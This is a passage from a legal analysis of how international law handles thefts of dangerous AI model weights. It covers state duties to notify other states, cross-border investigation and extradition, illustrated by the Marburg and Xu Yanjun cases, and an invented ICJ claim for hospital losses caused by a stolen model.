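| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs others | States that appear concerned, and the IAEA where appropriate | WHO |
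| Content | Time, place, cause, details of the release, weather, protective steps | No fixed list, but whatever helps to protect or recover the material | Cases, deaths, test results, source, measures taken |
| Confidentiality | A state can supply details in confidence | A state may withhold what would jeopardize its security, and recipients need its consent to pass on confidential details | WHO limits wider sharing until, for example, it confirms international spread |
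| If a state stays silent | Talks, then arbitration or the ICJ, unless a state has opted out | Much the same | WHO can act on unofficial reports and inform other states |

### Marburg virus in Tanzania

In January 2025 WHO had to rely on unofficial reports about Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The first presumed patient, a woman in Tanzania's Kagera region, had died on 16 December 2024. On 10 January WHO (2025) heard from sources in the country that six people had fallen ill and five had died. Three days later it alerted other governments through a secure website.

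Tanzania's health minister then said that all suspected patients had tested negative as of 15 January. WHO's director-general replied that the country should send its samples to international reference laboratories, according to ASCP's *No One In Tanzania Has Tested Positive For Marburg Virus, Government Says* (2025). On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan confirmed one case. The Star's *Tanzania finally confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease* (2025) described this as an about-turn. By 10 February WHO (2025) had counted ten confirmed or probable cases. All ten patients died, eight of them before the government confirmed the outbreak.

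It is hard to say whether Tanzania broke the 24-hour rule, because that period starts with the assessment and the early tests may really have been negative. There is also no proof that an earlier announcement would have saved anyone. But because WHO used unofficial reports, neighboring countries had a week's warning before the official declaration.

No international body could do the same for weights. If an employee told a foreign newspaper that someone had stolen a model, nobody would have the authority to demand that the government answer within a day.

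### Article 17 without a treaty

A claimant state with no treaty to rely on could invoke Article 17 of the International Law Commission's Prevention Articles. It requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", which the Commission says means immediately upon learning of the emergency. The emergency can result from human conduct, which would include a theft. A separate article lets states withhold information vital to national security, but the commentary links that exception to other duties to inform and does not mention Article 17, so a government would struggle to use the exception to justify complete silence.

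But Article 17 applies only to activities that the articles cover, so the requirement of physical consequences probably excludes weights here too. The claimant would have to show that customary law requires emergency warnings more generally. The Commission lists similar duties in agreements on nuclear accidents, oil spills, rivers, the sea and biodiversity. So many agreements suggest that states regard such warnings as normal. But states wrote these duties one subject at a time, mostly for the environment, and have not written one for software.

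It is also unsettled whether customary law contains an independent duty to notify. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* examines two linked disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over work near a border river. The ICJ found that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road before building it, but that it had not breached the duty to prevent harm, because there was no evidence of significant harm. The judges disagreed about whether the duty to assess was independent or part of due diligence.

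The same disagreement would matter if a government concealed a theft of weights and nobody was hurt. The silence would be a breach if notification is a separate duty, but if it is only one part of taking care, the Court's approach suggests that the claimant would also have to prove harm. Costa Rica's road was a planned project, though, and the case for a separate duty is stronger in an emergency. The Corfu Channel judgment supports such a duty when a government knows of a specific danger to life. So customary law plausibly requires a warning once the government learns of a planned attack, but it is doubtful that the theft alone requires one.

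### A notice for leaked weights

A treaty could remove that doubt. The design below borrows from the older rules, and no government is known to have proposed it.

The first difficulty is deciding **what counts as a leak**, since nothing goes missing when someone copies a file. The trigger for telling other states would have to be reasonable suspicion, as in the Treaty of Almelo. Suspicion would be reasonable if a copy appeared outside the developer's network, if records showed a large unexplained transfer from a machine that held the weights, or if an intruder had enough access to copy them and the developer could not rule out that the intruder had done so. An encrypted copy would not count unless the thief might also have the key.

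A short version of the health decision tool could keep governments from receiving too many notices. A state would have to notify other states only if the model could give real help to someone planning a serious attack and was clearly more dangerous than models anyone can download.

The robbed state should first tell the states that can act quickly: the state where the copy seems to be, any state the thief seems to be targeting, and states whose own developers may have the same weakness. It could tell other governments within a few days through their cybersecurity contact points, which the UN already lists in a directory. It might reasonably leave out a government that it suspects of the theft, but not if it learned that a gang was about to attack hospitals in that country.

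The notice should say what the model can do, roughly when the thief copied it, whether the copy is complete and what signs of its use to look for. It should leave out the location of other copies and how investigators discovered the theft. It should also leave out the flaw that the thief used, until the developer has fixed it.

Recipients could then ask companies that rent out AI chips to look for new customers running a model of that size. Police could watch criminal markets for a sale. Hospitals could move their backups offline and practice working without computers. These steps would help but would not end the danger. After hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in 2026, health authorities followed all identified contacts for 42 days and confirmed that transmission had stopped, according to WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026). States could not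 confirm that a stolen model had stopped spreading, because nobody could draw up a reliable list of the people who had received it.

### A theft discovered three weeks late

Suppose a thief finishes copying a dangerous model's weights on 1 March, and the developer notices on 22 March.

| Date | What happens | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The thief finishes copying, and nobody notices | It cannot give notice of a theft it does not know about |
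| 22 March | The developer finds a large unexplained transfer in its records and tells its government | Assess the report within 48 hours |
| 24 March | Officials cannot rule out a complete copy | Send a provisional notice within 24 hours |
| 25 March | The first recipients get the notice | Prepare a version for all other states |
| 27 March | Investigators confirm that the copy is complete | Tell all states what the model can do and what signs to look for |
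| 2 April | The developer fixes the flaw | Share the technical details |
| 10 April | A gang uses the model against hospitals abroad | Pass on anything that could help to stop the attack |

If the hospitals' government is among the first told, it has 16 days to prepare. The hospitals would have had eight days if the developer's government had waited for both proof and a repair before telling anyone.

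The first warning comes 24 days after the theft but only three days after the government heard of it. A court should consider the first three weeks when judging whether the government had required proper monitoring, and only the last three days when judging whether it gave notice in time. Even three days might be too slow under Article 17. If the developer's first report named a likely target, the government should call that country the same day.

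Had the gang attacked on 10 March, no rule on notification could have helped.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

A government may know about the theft only from a spy or an intercepted message, and a notice could **expose the source**. The nuclear theft convention lets a state withhold information that would jeopardize its security, which protects the source but is broad enough to excuse saying nothing at all. The International Law Commission's exception is better because a state that relies on it must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the kind of harm to expect. Warning that someone has stolen a certain model reveals far less than explaining how the government found out.

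A notice could also reveal a vulnerability to other thieves. WHO reduced a comparable risk in the Marburg case by alerting governments on its secure site before it told the public. The same approach would help with weights, but nearly 200 governments are unlikely to keep a secret for long. It would be safer to give details of an unrepaired flaw only to states whose developers might have the same one.

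The objection that a notice may **tip off the thief** is harder to answer, because the thief could then go into hiding, sell the copy or use it before anyone is ready. States accept some of this risk under the nuclear theft convention. They share information through diplomatic or other agreed channels, and the robbed state chooses whom to tell. National law may limit what a state can pass on, but the convention has no express exception for an unfinished investigation. Secrecy is more useful when the thief has a container of uranium, which the police may still recover, than when the thief has a file that can be copied in hours. A delay of a day or two seems justified if the police know where the only stolen copy is and are about to seize it, but a delay of several weeks does not.

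A duty to report thefts could **discourage companies from looking** for them. The health rules address the same problem among governments by requiring states to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, so a state that fails to look may already be in breach. WHO also advised other countries not to restrict travel or trade with Tanzania, which made admitting an outbreak less damaging. Governments could similarly promise not to ban a developer's products merely because it had reported a theft. But promising the company's state immunity from claims would deprive victims of redress, and the Commission's commentary says that emergency measures do not affect such claims. A developer might still prefer not to know about thefts, so its government would have to require it to keep records of access and transfers, and send inspectors to read them.

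## The Xu Yanjun case: helping another state investigate

After a theft of weights, investigators will often need evidence from another country, and perhaps an arrest there. The United States got both from Belgium in the case of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal jet engine technology. A state that refuses such help may leave the thief free and the stolen copy in use, but unless a treaty requires it to help, refusing probably does not breach international law.

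### An arrest in Belgium

Xu joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to give talks in China and used the visits to collect trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, some of them hacked or copied computers in the guests' hotel rooms while others took the guests to dinner.

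In 2017 an engineer at the American company GE Aviation accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. Before the trip he downloaded five restricted training files without permission. The FBI interviewed him that November, and he agreed to cooperate. FBI agents then wrote to Xu in the engineer's name and, with GE's help, sent a two-page document marked as proprietary. According to *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, the engineer told Xu that he could not return to China that spring because GE needed him in Europe. Xu agreed to meet him there and asked him to bring his work computer.

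The change of venue made the arrest possible. China was very unlikely to hand over its own intelligence officer, and the FBI has no power to arrest people abroad. Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague on 1 April 2018 at the FBI's request. Belgium extradited Xu that October, according to RANE's *A Sting Operation Lifts the Lid on Chinese Espionage* (2018).

The FBI could run the sting without foreign help, but much of the other evidence came from the arrest. Xu was carrying $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and a card reader. Phones seized from the two men held messages about his intelligence work and his attempts on other companies. Investigators also recovered a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades. They got nothing from a fourth phone because someone wiped it remotely soon after the arrest. A thief's accomplices could delete or move a stolen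 model just as quickly.

A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The judge estimated that Xu had meant to cost GE about $50 million, assuming a rival engine would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year. Like the payment ordered in the Trenchant case, that figure covers only the company's loss.

Xu served about a third of his sentence. President Biden released him in November 2024 "in the national interest", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that the release was part of an exchange for three Americans imprisoned in China. Belgium, which had risked angering China by helping, did not control how the case ended.

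### How a request for evidence works

Extradition transfers a suspect, while mutual legal assistance transfers evidence. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, has rules on both. If American investigators found that a stolen copy of a model's weights had passed through a rented server in Belgium, they could seek evidence from that server through mutual legal assistance.

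They would first ask Belgium to **preserve the data**. Belgium can order the company that runs the server to keep its records for at least 60 days. Each party must have a contact point available at any hour for urgent requests. The conditions are light because the company only has to keep the records at this stage.

The US Justice Department would then send a formal request describing the suspected crime, the records it wants and why it needs them. Belgian officials would check the request and obtain whatever court order their own law requires.

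Many states will search for evidence on another state's behalf only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a test called **dual criminality**. The two laws need not use the same name for the crime, so a request can still pass if one country calls it economic espionage and the other calls it hacking.

Belgium could refuse if it considered the offense political, or if it thought helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. It could also postpone its answer to protect its own investigation. It would have to give reasons for refusing or postponing.

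If Belgium agreed, it would hand over the records, possibly on condition that the United States use them only for the investigation described in the request. A government that later wanted to use them in an international court might need Belgium's consent.

These procedures are slow. In a 2014 assessment, the committee of states that oversees the convention found that replies normally took six to 24 months and that investigators abandoned many requests. Xu's extradition took about six months even though Belgium was willing and already had him in custody. A gang with stolen weights might need only days to start using them.

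### One treaty in force and two waiting

States have tried to speed up the process with a second protocol to the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2022. It would let investigators ask a foreign company directly for a customer's details and get faster help in emergencies, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. It needs five ratifications and has four, from Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia.

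The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant to have a wider membership. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024 after a campaign by Russia. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it but only three have ratified it, out of the 40 needed. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam (*United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). Russia's government planned to send the convention to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

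The table combines these figures with the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), which is current as of June.

| | Budapest Convention | Second protocol | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2022 | 2025 |
| States that have joined | 82 | 4 | 3 |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Party | Signed only | Not signed |
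| Belgium | Party | Signed only | Signed only |
| China and Russia | Outside | Outside | Signed only |

Even if the UN convention enters into force, it will not apply between the United States and China unless the United States joins. The two countries have a general agreement on legal assistance, signed in 2000, but it also allows either country to refuse a request on security grounds.

### Is copying weights one of the crimes?

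A hacker who breaks into a developer's network commits illegal access under both conventions, which cover entering any part of a computer system "without right". The copying itself fits the conventions' offences less well. Both make it a crime to damage, delete, alter or suppress data, but copying weights leaves the original intact.

The UN convention also has an offense of theft or fraud, and it defines property to include intangible assets. But the offender must cause "a loss of property to another person", according to the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), and a developer whose weights are copied still has them. A prosecutor could argue that the developer has lost the value of having sole possession, but a court might well reject this as too loose a reading of a criminal law.

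The larger gap concerns insiders. An employee whose job includes access to the weights might not be entering the system "without right", even if company rules forbid copying. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager who sold his employer's exploits, had legitimate access to the code.

The conventions partly fill this gap, because their rules on sharing evidence cover more than the crimes they list. The Budapest Convention covers electronic evidence of any criminal offense, and the UN convention covers evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Xu's charges carried maximum sentences of 10 and 15 years, so a similar charge against an employee who stole weights would qualify. Extradition under the conventions is mostly limited to the listed crimes, so the developer's state would probably need a separate extradition treaty with the country an insider had fled to.

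Poor security can also weaken a request for help. The UN convention lets a state limit the crime of illegal access to cases in which the intruder gets past security measures, and Azerbaijan has done so. If a developer left a copy of its weights on an open server by mistake, someone in Azerbaijan who downloaded it might have committed no crime there. A request for Azerbaijan's help could then fail the dual criminality test.

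Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol to the UN convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to add intellectual property offenses, which might cover stolen weights, and that Russia wants to add the criminal use of AI. The European Union wants any new offenses to be narrow, and Britain would first ask whether existing agreements, including the convention, leave a gap. Insiders copying weights seems a plausible example of such a gap. But the convention already covers evidence of serious crimes, so the main benefit of a new offense would be easier extradition.

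### A trail through three states

Suppose the trail from an American developer leads to a rented server in Belgium, then to one in Vietnam that holds the stolen copy, and finally to an office of the intelligence service that ordered the theft.

| Server | What investigators want | Basis for asking | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Connection records | Budapest Convention | Quick preservation, then records after some months |
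| Vietnam | The stolen copy and records of who used it | No cybercrime treaty that binds both countries | Depends on Vietnam's law and goodwill |
| Sponsoring state | The hackers' computers and orders | Any general treaty the two states have | Refusal on security grounds |

Two requests at six to 24 months each would take one to four years if investigators had to wait for full answers from Belgium and Vietnam before approaching the third state. The Budapest Convention can speed up the first step. If Belgium finds that a company in another country also handled the traffic, Belgium must quickly disclose enough to identify that company and the route. The Americans could then contact Vietnam within days.

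Vietnam has ratified the UN convention, but that would not help the United States, which has not signed it. Vietnam has also declared that it will carry out the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements and reciprocity, so a state that joined later might still have to negotiate with Vietnam first.

**Informal police contact** may achieve more in the first week than a formal request. American police could tell Vietnamese police where the copy is, and the Vietnamese could open their own investigation and seize the server under Vietnamese law. Police can also exchange names and technical clues informally. But they usually cannot force a company to hand over private records without a court order, and a judge in the requesting country may want evidence that came through formal channels.

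A **joint investigation team** suits a longer case. Under the second protocol, the United States and Belgium could agree on a team whose members share what they find. If the team needed a search in Belgium, its Belgian members could ask their own authorities to carry it out, without a separate request from the United States. States can already form such teams under some other agreements. But a team works only between governments that trust each other, so it would not include the state that sponsored the theft.

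### When the sponsor refuses

Criminal investigators will usually have no way around the sponsoring state's refusal to help. Foreign police cannot search its offices, and the UN convention expressly denies states any right to exercise police powers on one another's territory. Prosecutors can charge the hackers and wait for one of them to travel, as Xu did. A trial without the suspect achieves little, as the Dutch found when their conviction of A. Q. Khan was overturned.

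A state may still be able to challenge a refusal legally if a treaty applies. In 2008 the ICJ ruled on France's refusal to give Djibouti the file on a French judge's death. A French investigating judge had found that the file contained secret intelligence documents. The Court held that a state has very wide discretion under a security exception but must use it in good faith. It accepted that France's reasons fell within the exception, but found that France had broken the treaty by not giving those reasons to Djibouti. The Court granted no remedy beyond the judgment itself, and Djibouti did not get the file.

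A state sponsor that refuses in bad faith to help investigate could be in breach, but bad faith would be hard to prove when the evidence is in the sponsor's own files. There may also be no court to hear the claim, because all three states that have ratified the UN convention have rejected its clause on taking disputes to the ICJ.

### Refusing without a treaty

States have created duties to extradite and share evidence through treaties, nearly always with exceptions, which suggests they do not believe customary law already requires such help. In 2015 the UN group of government experts agreed that states should respond to appropriate requests from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, but listed this too as a voluntary norm. Merely refusing to hand over records is therefore probably lawful, and it does not make the theft the refusing state's own act. In the Tehran embassy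 case, Iran's leader went much further by endorsing the occupation.

A state that refuses to help investigate may still breach international law in another way. If the Vietnamese government knew that a gang was using the server to attack foreign hospitals and left it running, a claimant could rely on the Corfu Channel principle, whether or not Vietnam shared any evidence.

A government may also be at fault for making no effort to catch a criminal. In *Janes* (1925), a claims commission ordered Mexico to pay $12,000 because its authorities had done too little to catch the known killer of an American mine manager. By analogy, a state that knew who had stolen the weights and never investigated might be responsible for that failure. But the victim in *Janes* was living in Mexico, which owed protection to foreigners on its territory, and a developer whose weights are stolen from abroad cannot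 rely on that duty so easily.

The state that refuses to help could also be the developer's own. Suppose a gang uses weights stolen from a US company to shut down hospitals in another country, and that country's government asks the United States for the company's access records. The records could help identify the thief, but they might also show that the company had ignored basic precautions and that US officials had never checked. The United States could refuse on security grounds, perhaps sincerely, since the records would reveal how the company protects its remaining copies. It would then be withholding some of the best evidence of its own negligence, and without a treaty the other government would probably have no legal claim over the refusal itself.

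## An imagined claim, from theft to remedy

The following dispute is invented. In January an inspector in state A reports that any engineer at a frontier developer can copy the weights of a dangerous model without a colleague's approval. A's government does nothing. In March spies from state B use an engineer's stolen login to copy the weights. A corrupt officer in B's spy agency sells a copy to a criminal group, which uses the model in June to shut down hospitals in state C. C puts its losses at $500 million and asks A to pay.

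C could also claim against B, but B denies everything and holds most of the evidence. A's company has admitted that its weights were stolen, and the involvement of another state's spies does not excuse A. But it is doubtful that international law obliges A to make companies secure their weights. Before C could argue that it does, C would have to find a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the claim.

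### No court without consent

The ICJ can rule only on states that have consented to its jurisdiction, a principle that its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) describes as fundamental. More than seventy states have accepted that jurisdiction in advance for disputes with other states that have done the same, so C's prospects depend heavily on which country A is.

| If A is | Its general acceptance of the Court | What C could do |
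|---|---|---|
| United States | Withdrawn in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it | Rely on a treaty clause or ask for consent |
| China | None in force | The same |
| United Kingdom | In force, with exceptions | Sue, if C has also accepted, has never belonged to the Commonwealth and gives six months' notice |

Britain can change its terms with immediate effect, so the six months' notice would give it time to exclude C's claim before C could file it.

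Many treaties have a clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, but only disputes about the treaty's subject. Bosnia sued Serbia under such a clause in the Genocide Convention, and the Court could not rule on any other breach, however serious. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), about a Uruguayan factory on a shared river, the Court could apply the two countries' river treaty but could not consider Argentina's complaint about the factory's smell. So C could hardly use a treaty on aviation or consular staff to bring a claim about weights.

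A could also consent to this one case, even after C filed it. France did so when Djibouti sued it over the file on a judge's death. But a government that expects to lose has little reason to consent.

If C got A before the Court, A might object that the judges could not decide the case without B. In 1954, the ICJ refused to decide a dispute over looted gold because it would first have had to rule on the conduct of Albania, which was not taking part. C could probably avoid this problem, because it needs to prove only that someone stole the weights and that A should have made the theft harder. The ICJ's *Armed Activities* judgment (2022) gives C some support. The Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo for invading it, even though it had no jurisdiction over Rwanda, whose army had fought Uganda's on Congolese territory.

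Arbitration also needs A's consent, but A might find it easier to accept. The two governments could choose the arbitrators and keep the hearings private. They could also agree on the rules beforehand, as Britain and the United States did for the *Alabama* arbitration. If the gang had attacked hospitals in several countries, a claims commission would suit the dispute better, because it can process many similar losses together. Eritrea and Ethiopia set one up after their 1998–2000 war.

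C and A would most likely negotiate. In *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, McIntyre (2020) observes that courts have rarely found states responsible for harm to shared rivers, even though the damage is usually obvious and its source easy to identify. States have instead turned to negotiated settlements, treaty bodies that oversee compliance, and rules that make companies liable, though McIntyre thinks these have had very limited success.

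The law still affects what each side can get in a negotiation. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) argues that unclear rules strengthen the bargaining position of the states that emit the most greenhouse gas. Unclear rules on securing weights would help A in the same way. C's lawyers would also have few precedents to cite. The United Nations Secretariat's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2013) identified only five international decisions in which anyone had invoked the ILC Prevention Articles.

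### The evidence is in A's files

Suppose A agrees to go to the ICJ. C must then show what A's officials knew about the developer's security and what they required of the developer. The inspector's report is a state secret, and the access records belong to the company.

In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, but that the other side should cooperate by providing relevant evidence it holds. Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts about the factory. The ICJ was not persuaded, because Uruguay's data were available and Argentina had collected plenty of its own. C has a much better argument for relaxing the rule than Argentina had, because C has no lawful way to test a company's network in A, while Argentina could take water samples from its side of the river.

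A single bad result may also prove little. On 9 January 2008 the factory's waste water contained 13 milligrams per liter of certain chlorine compounds, more than twice the limit of 6. The Court found no breach because Argentina had not shown that this was more than an isolated episode. If C could show only that one engineer had once copied the weights without approval, A would argue that this too was an isolated episode. The inspector's report is valuable because it describes a standing weakness that officials knew about.

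C will find it especially hard to prove that A did *not* act, since no document records an inspection that never took place. The ICJ addressed this problem in its 2010 judgment on Guinea's complaint that Congo had mistreated the businessman Ahmadou Sadio Diallo. It said that a claimant cannot generally be expected to prove that an authority failed to follow a procedure, because an authority that did follow it can usually produce records to show this. C could argue that if A ordered the company to fix its controls, A should be able to produce the order.

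A might refuse to hand over documents on grounds of national security. The ICJ can request them and formally note a refusal, but it has been reluctant to do more. In the genocide case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia twice asked for complete copies. The Court declined both requests, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the gaps, but did not say what conclusions, if any, it drew. In the Congo case, it said it cannot presume that missing evidence would have supported one side.

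This practice favors a secretive government. It was perhaps tolerable when the claimant had the archive of a criminal tribunal, but C has nothing comparable. It would be fairer for the Court to appoint experts to read the records in private and report only what the judges need to know. The Court appointed experts in the Congo case, though only to help value the damage. If A refused even that arrangement, the judges would have good reason to give more weight to C's indirect evidence, as the Court did for Britain in the Corfu Channel case.

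The ICJ prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to officials' statements that go against their own state's interests. It is cautious about material prepared for the case or coming from a single source. The inspector's testimony and a minister's admission in parliament would therefore help C a great deal, while a newspaper story based on unnamed sources would add little. The company's admission of weak security would help to prove the weakness, but not that officials knew about it.

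The standard of proof rises with the seriousness of the charge. The Court required fully conclusive evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty that it had failed to prevent it. C accuses A of carelessness, a much less serious charge, so somewhat weaker evidence should be enough.

### Srebrenica and the Congo

Suppose the inspector testifies and the Court finds that A breached its duty. C may still get no money, because it must also prove that the breach caused its loss.

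The obstacle is the 2007 genocide judgment, which decided the first case one country had brought against another for breaching the Genocide Convention (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The Court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed its duty to prevent it. Serbia's leaders had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and must have known of the serious risk, yet they did nothing.

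The ICJ could find this breach without deciding whether an effort by Serbia would have succeeded, because the duty was to try. But compensation required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and the deaths. Bosnia had to show, with enough certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. The Court was not convinced, so it ordered no compensation, though it did declare that Serbia had broken the convention.

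Most claims about a failure to prevent something will face this difficulty, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But the judgment is slightly less damaging for C than it looks. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, points out that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money. It is also easier to show that a missing security control would have stopped a particular theft than that diplomatic pressure would have stopped an army.

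The approach in the *Armed Activities* case is more helpful to C, but the facts were very different. Uganda's army occupied Ituri, a district of eastern Congo, during the war of 1998 to 2003. Uganda had a duty to restrain other armed groups there and failed to do so. The ICJ held that Uganda had to pay for harm those groups did in Ituri unless it could prove that its failure had not caused the harm. Uganda cited the genocide judgment, but the Court rejected the comparison because that case had not involved an occupation.

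The Ituri rule, which would require A to prove that the spies would have succeeded anyway, probably does not apply. A governs its own territory, but it did not control the hospitals or the people who attacked them, and the Court said in Corfu Channel that territorial control does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Outside Ituri, the Court applied the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove causation.

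C would also have to show that the spies, the corrupt officer and the gang did not break the legal link between A's conduct and the harm. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, explains that lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and then whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Marques argues that a known method of attack should not count as an unforeseeable interruption. He is writing about states' own cyber operations, but the argument also fits stolen logins well. The sale to the gang is harder for C, because A could have foreseen that a spy agency would want the weights without foreseeing that the agency would lose its copy.

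### What is a two-thirds chance worth?

Suppose experts agree that a model as poorly protected as this one had a 30 percent chance of being stolen during the year, and that reasonable rules would have reduced the chance to 10 percent. Thieves would take 30 of 100 such models under the lax rules and 10 under the reasonable ones. The reasonable rules would therefore have prevented 20 of the 30 thefts, or two thirds, but nobody can say for sure whether this theft was one of the 20.

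The judges could deal with that uncertainty in three ways. The table assumes that every theft leads to a $500 million loss.

| Award | For C alone | For all 30 thefts | Support in the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | The genocide judgment, unless two thirds is certain enough |
| Full payment | $500 million | $15 billion | The rule for occupied Ituri |
| Two thirds | $333 million | $10 billion | No direct support |

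The lax rules caused 20 extra thefts and therefore $10 billion of harm. Only the proportional award makes careless states pay that amount. With an award of nothing, they pay for none of the harm, while full payment charges them an extra $5 billion for thefts that would have happened anyway. The proportional award is the fairest of the three and gives governments the right incentive.

It is also the hardest to find in the case law. The Congo asked Uganda to pay 45 percent of the war damage across the country, a share meant to match the territory under Ugandan influence. The ICJ said that this figure had "no basis in law or in fact". The court did accept that judges may sometimes divide responsibility among several wrongdoers. But dividing damages between A and B assumes that both contributed to the loss, whereas the two-thirds figure reflects doubt about whether A contributed at all.

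The Court can also award a rough overall sum when it is sure that a breach caused harm but cannot measure how much. That would help C because the cost of a canceled operation is hard to estimate, but C would still have to prove that the breach caused its losses. The closest precedent for a discount comes from claims commissions, which have accepted weaker proof from large groups of victims and reduced the awards to reflect the uncertainty. If C wanted $333 million, it would do better to negotiate for a commission with such a rule than to ask the ICJ to create one.

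C might also win full payment under the test many national courts use in civil cases, which is only whether something is more likely than not. A two-thirds chance would pass. But the ICJ's phrase "sufficiently direct and certain" suggests a stricter test, and C would only narrowly pass the more lenient one. If there was a one-in-four chance that the gang would have done the same damage with a model anyone can download, the chance that A's failure made the difference falls to two thirds of three quarters, or exactly one half, and C would fail even the more lenient test.

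C should therefore rely on the details of the theft as far as it can, because averages are a poor basis for its case. If the spies had one engineer's login and were in the network for a single night, a rule requiring a second person's approval would almost certainly have stopped them, and C could hope for the full $500 million. If they had spent a year inside the network and controlled forty accounts, the rule would have made little difference, and C should expect nothing. The company's access records would show which of these happened, which gives C another reason to press for them.

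### What C could ask for

If A's rules were still lax when the case was heard, C could ask the Court to tell A to **end the breach**. This may matter more to C than compensation, because the next theft could be worse, and C would not have to prove what caused the June attack. In the genocide case, the Court found that Serbia was still failing to hand over suspects and said it must take effective steps to do so. A could probably choose how to comply, for example through a licensing law or an order to the company.

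C might also want **assurances** that A will not let the same thing happen again, such as a promise of yearly inspections. The Court turned down similar requests in the genocide case and in *Pulp Mills*, where it saw no special circumstances that justified ordering assurances. C's chances would improve if A had ignored several warnings or had already repealed a security rule before.

**Compensation** would cover proven losses but could not include punitive damages. C should also expect to get less than it asks for. The Congo claimed over $11 billion from Uganda, and the Court awarded $325 million, according to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*. That is less than 3 percent of the claim. Uganda was to pay in five yearly installments of $65 million, the last due in September 2026, according to *Armed activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a journal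 article on the award. The Congo had filed its case in 1999.

If C could not prove causation, it would probably have to settle for **satisfaction**, most likely a declaration that A had broken the law. Argentina received the same remedy in *Pulp Mills*, because Uruguay had approved the factory without first informing the two countries' river commission. A declaration would not pay for C's hospital repairs, but a ruling that states must make developers secure their weights would establish the duty on which every claim of this kind depends, and later claimants could rely on it.

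A different system would compensate victims whether or not A was at fault. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) recommend that the operator of a hazardous activity normally pay for harm abroad without proof of fault, and that industry or state funds cover what the operator cannot afford. This would suit hospitals much better than a lawsuit between governments. But the principles are not binding, and they cover the same activities as the ILC Prevention Articles, so they probably exclude weights for lack of physical consequences. A and C could still adopt the idea in a treaty.

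### If A will not pay

C might take **countermeasures**, for example by suspending A's airlines' rights under an aviation treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow this within limits. C must first call on A to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and C must stop them once A complies. C may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, so it could not shut down hospitals in A in response to the attack.

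C also may not take countermeasures once A has stopped the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides. If A tightened its rules soon after the attack and agreed to go to the ICJ, C would have to wait for the judgment.

If a court later found that A owed no duty, or had taken enough care, C's suspension of the aviation treaty would itself be a breach, and C would owe A reparation. Because the duty is so doubtful, a cautious government would begin with steps that are lawful whether or not A did anything wrong. It could recall its ambassador or, if no trade agreement forbids it, stop buying the developer's services.

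Even a judgment in C's favor might not produce payment. Albania did not settle its debt to Britain over the Corfu Channel mines until the 1990s, more than forty years after the Court's award. The UN Charter lets a winning state ask the Security Council to enforce an ICJ judgment, but if A were the United States, China or Britain, it could veto the request, as the United States did when Nicaragua sought enforcement in 1986.

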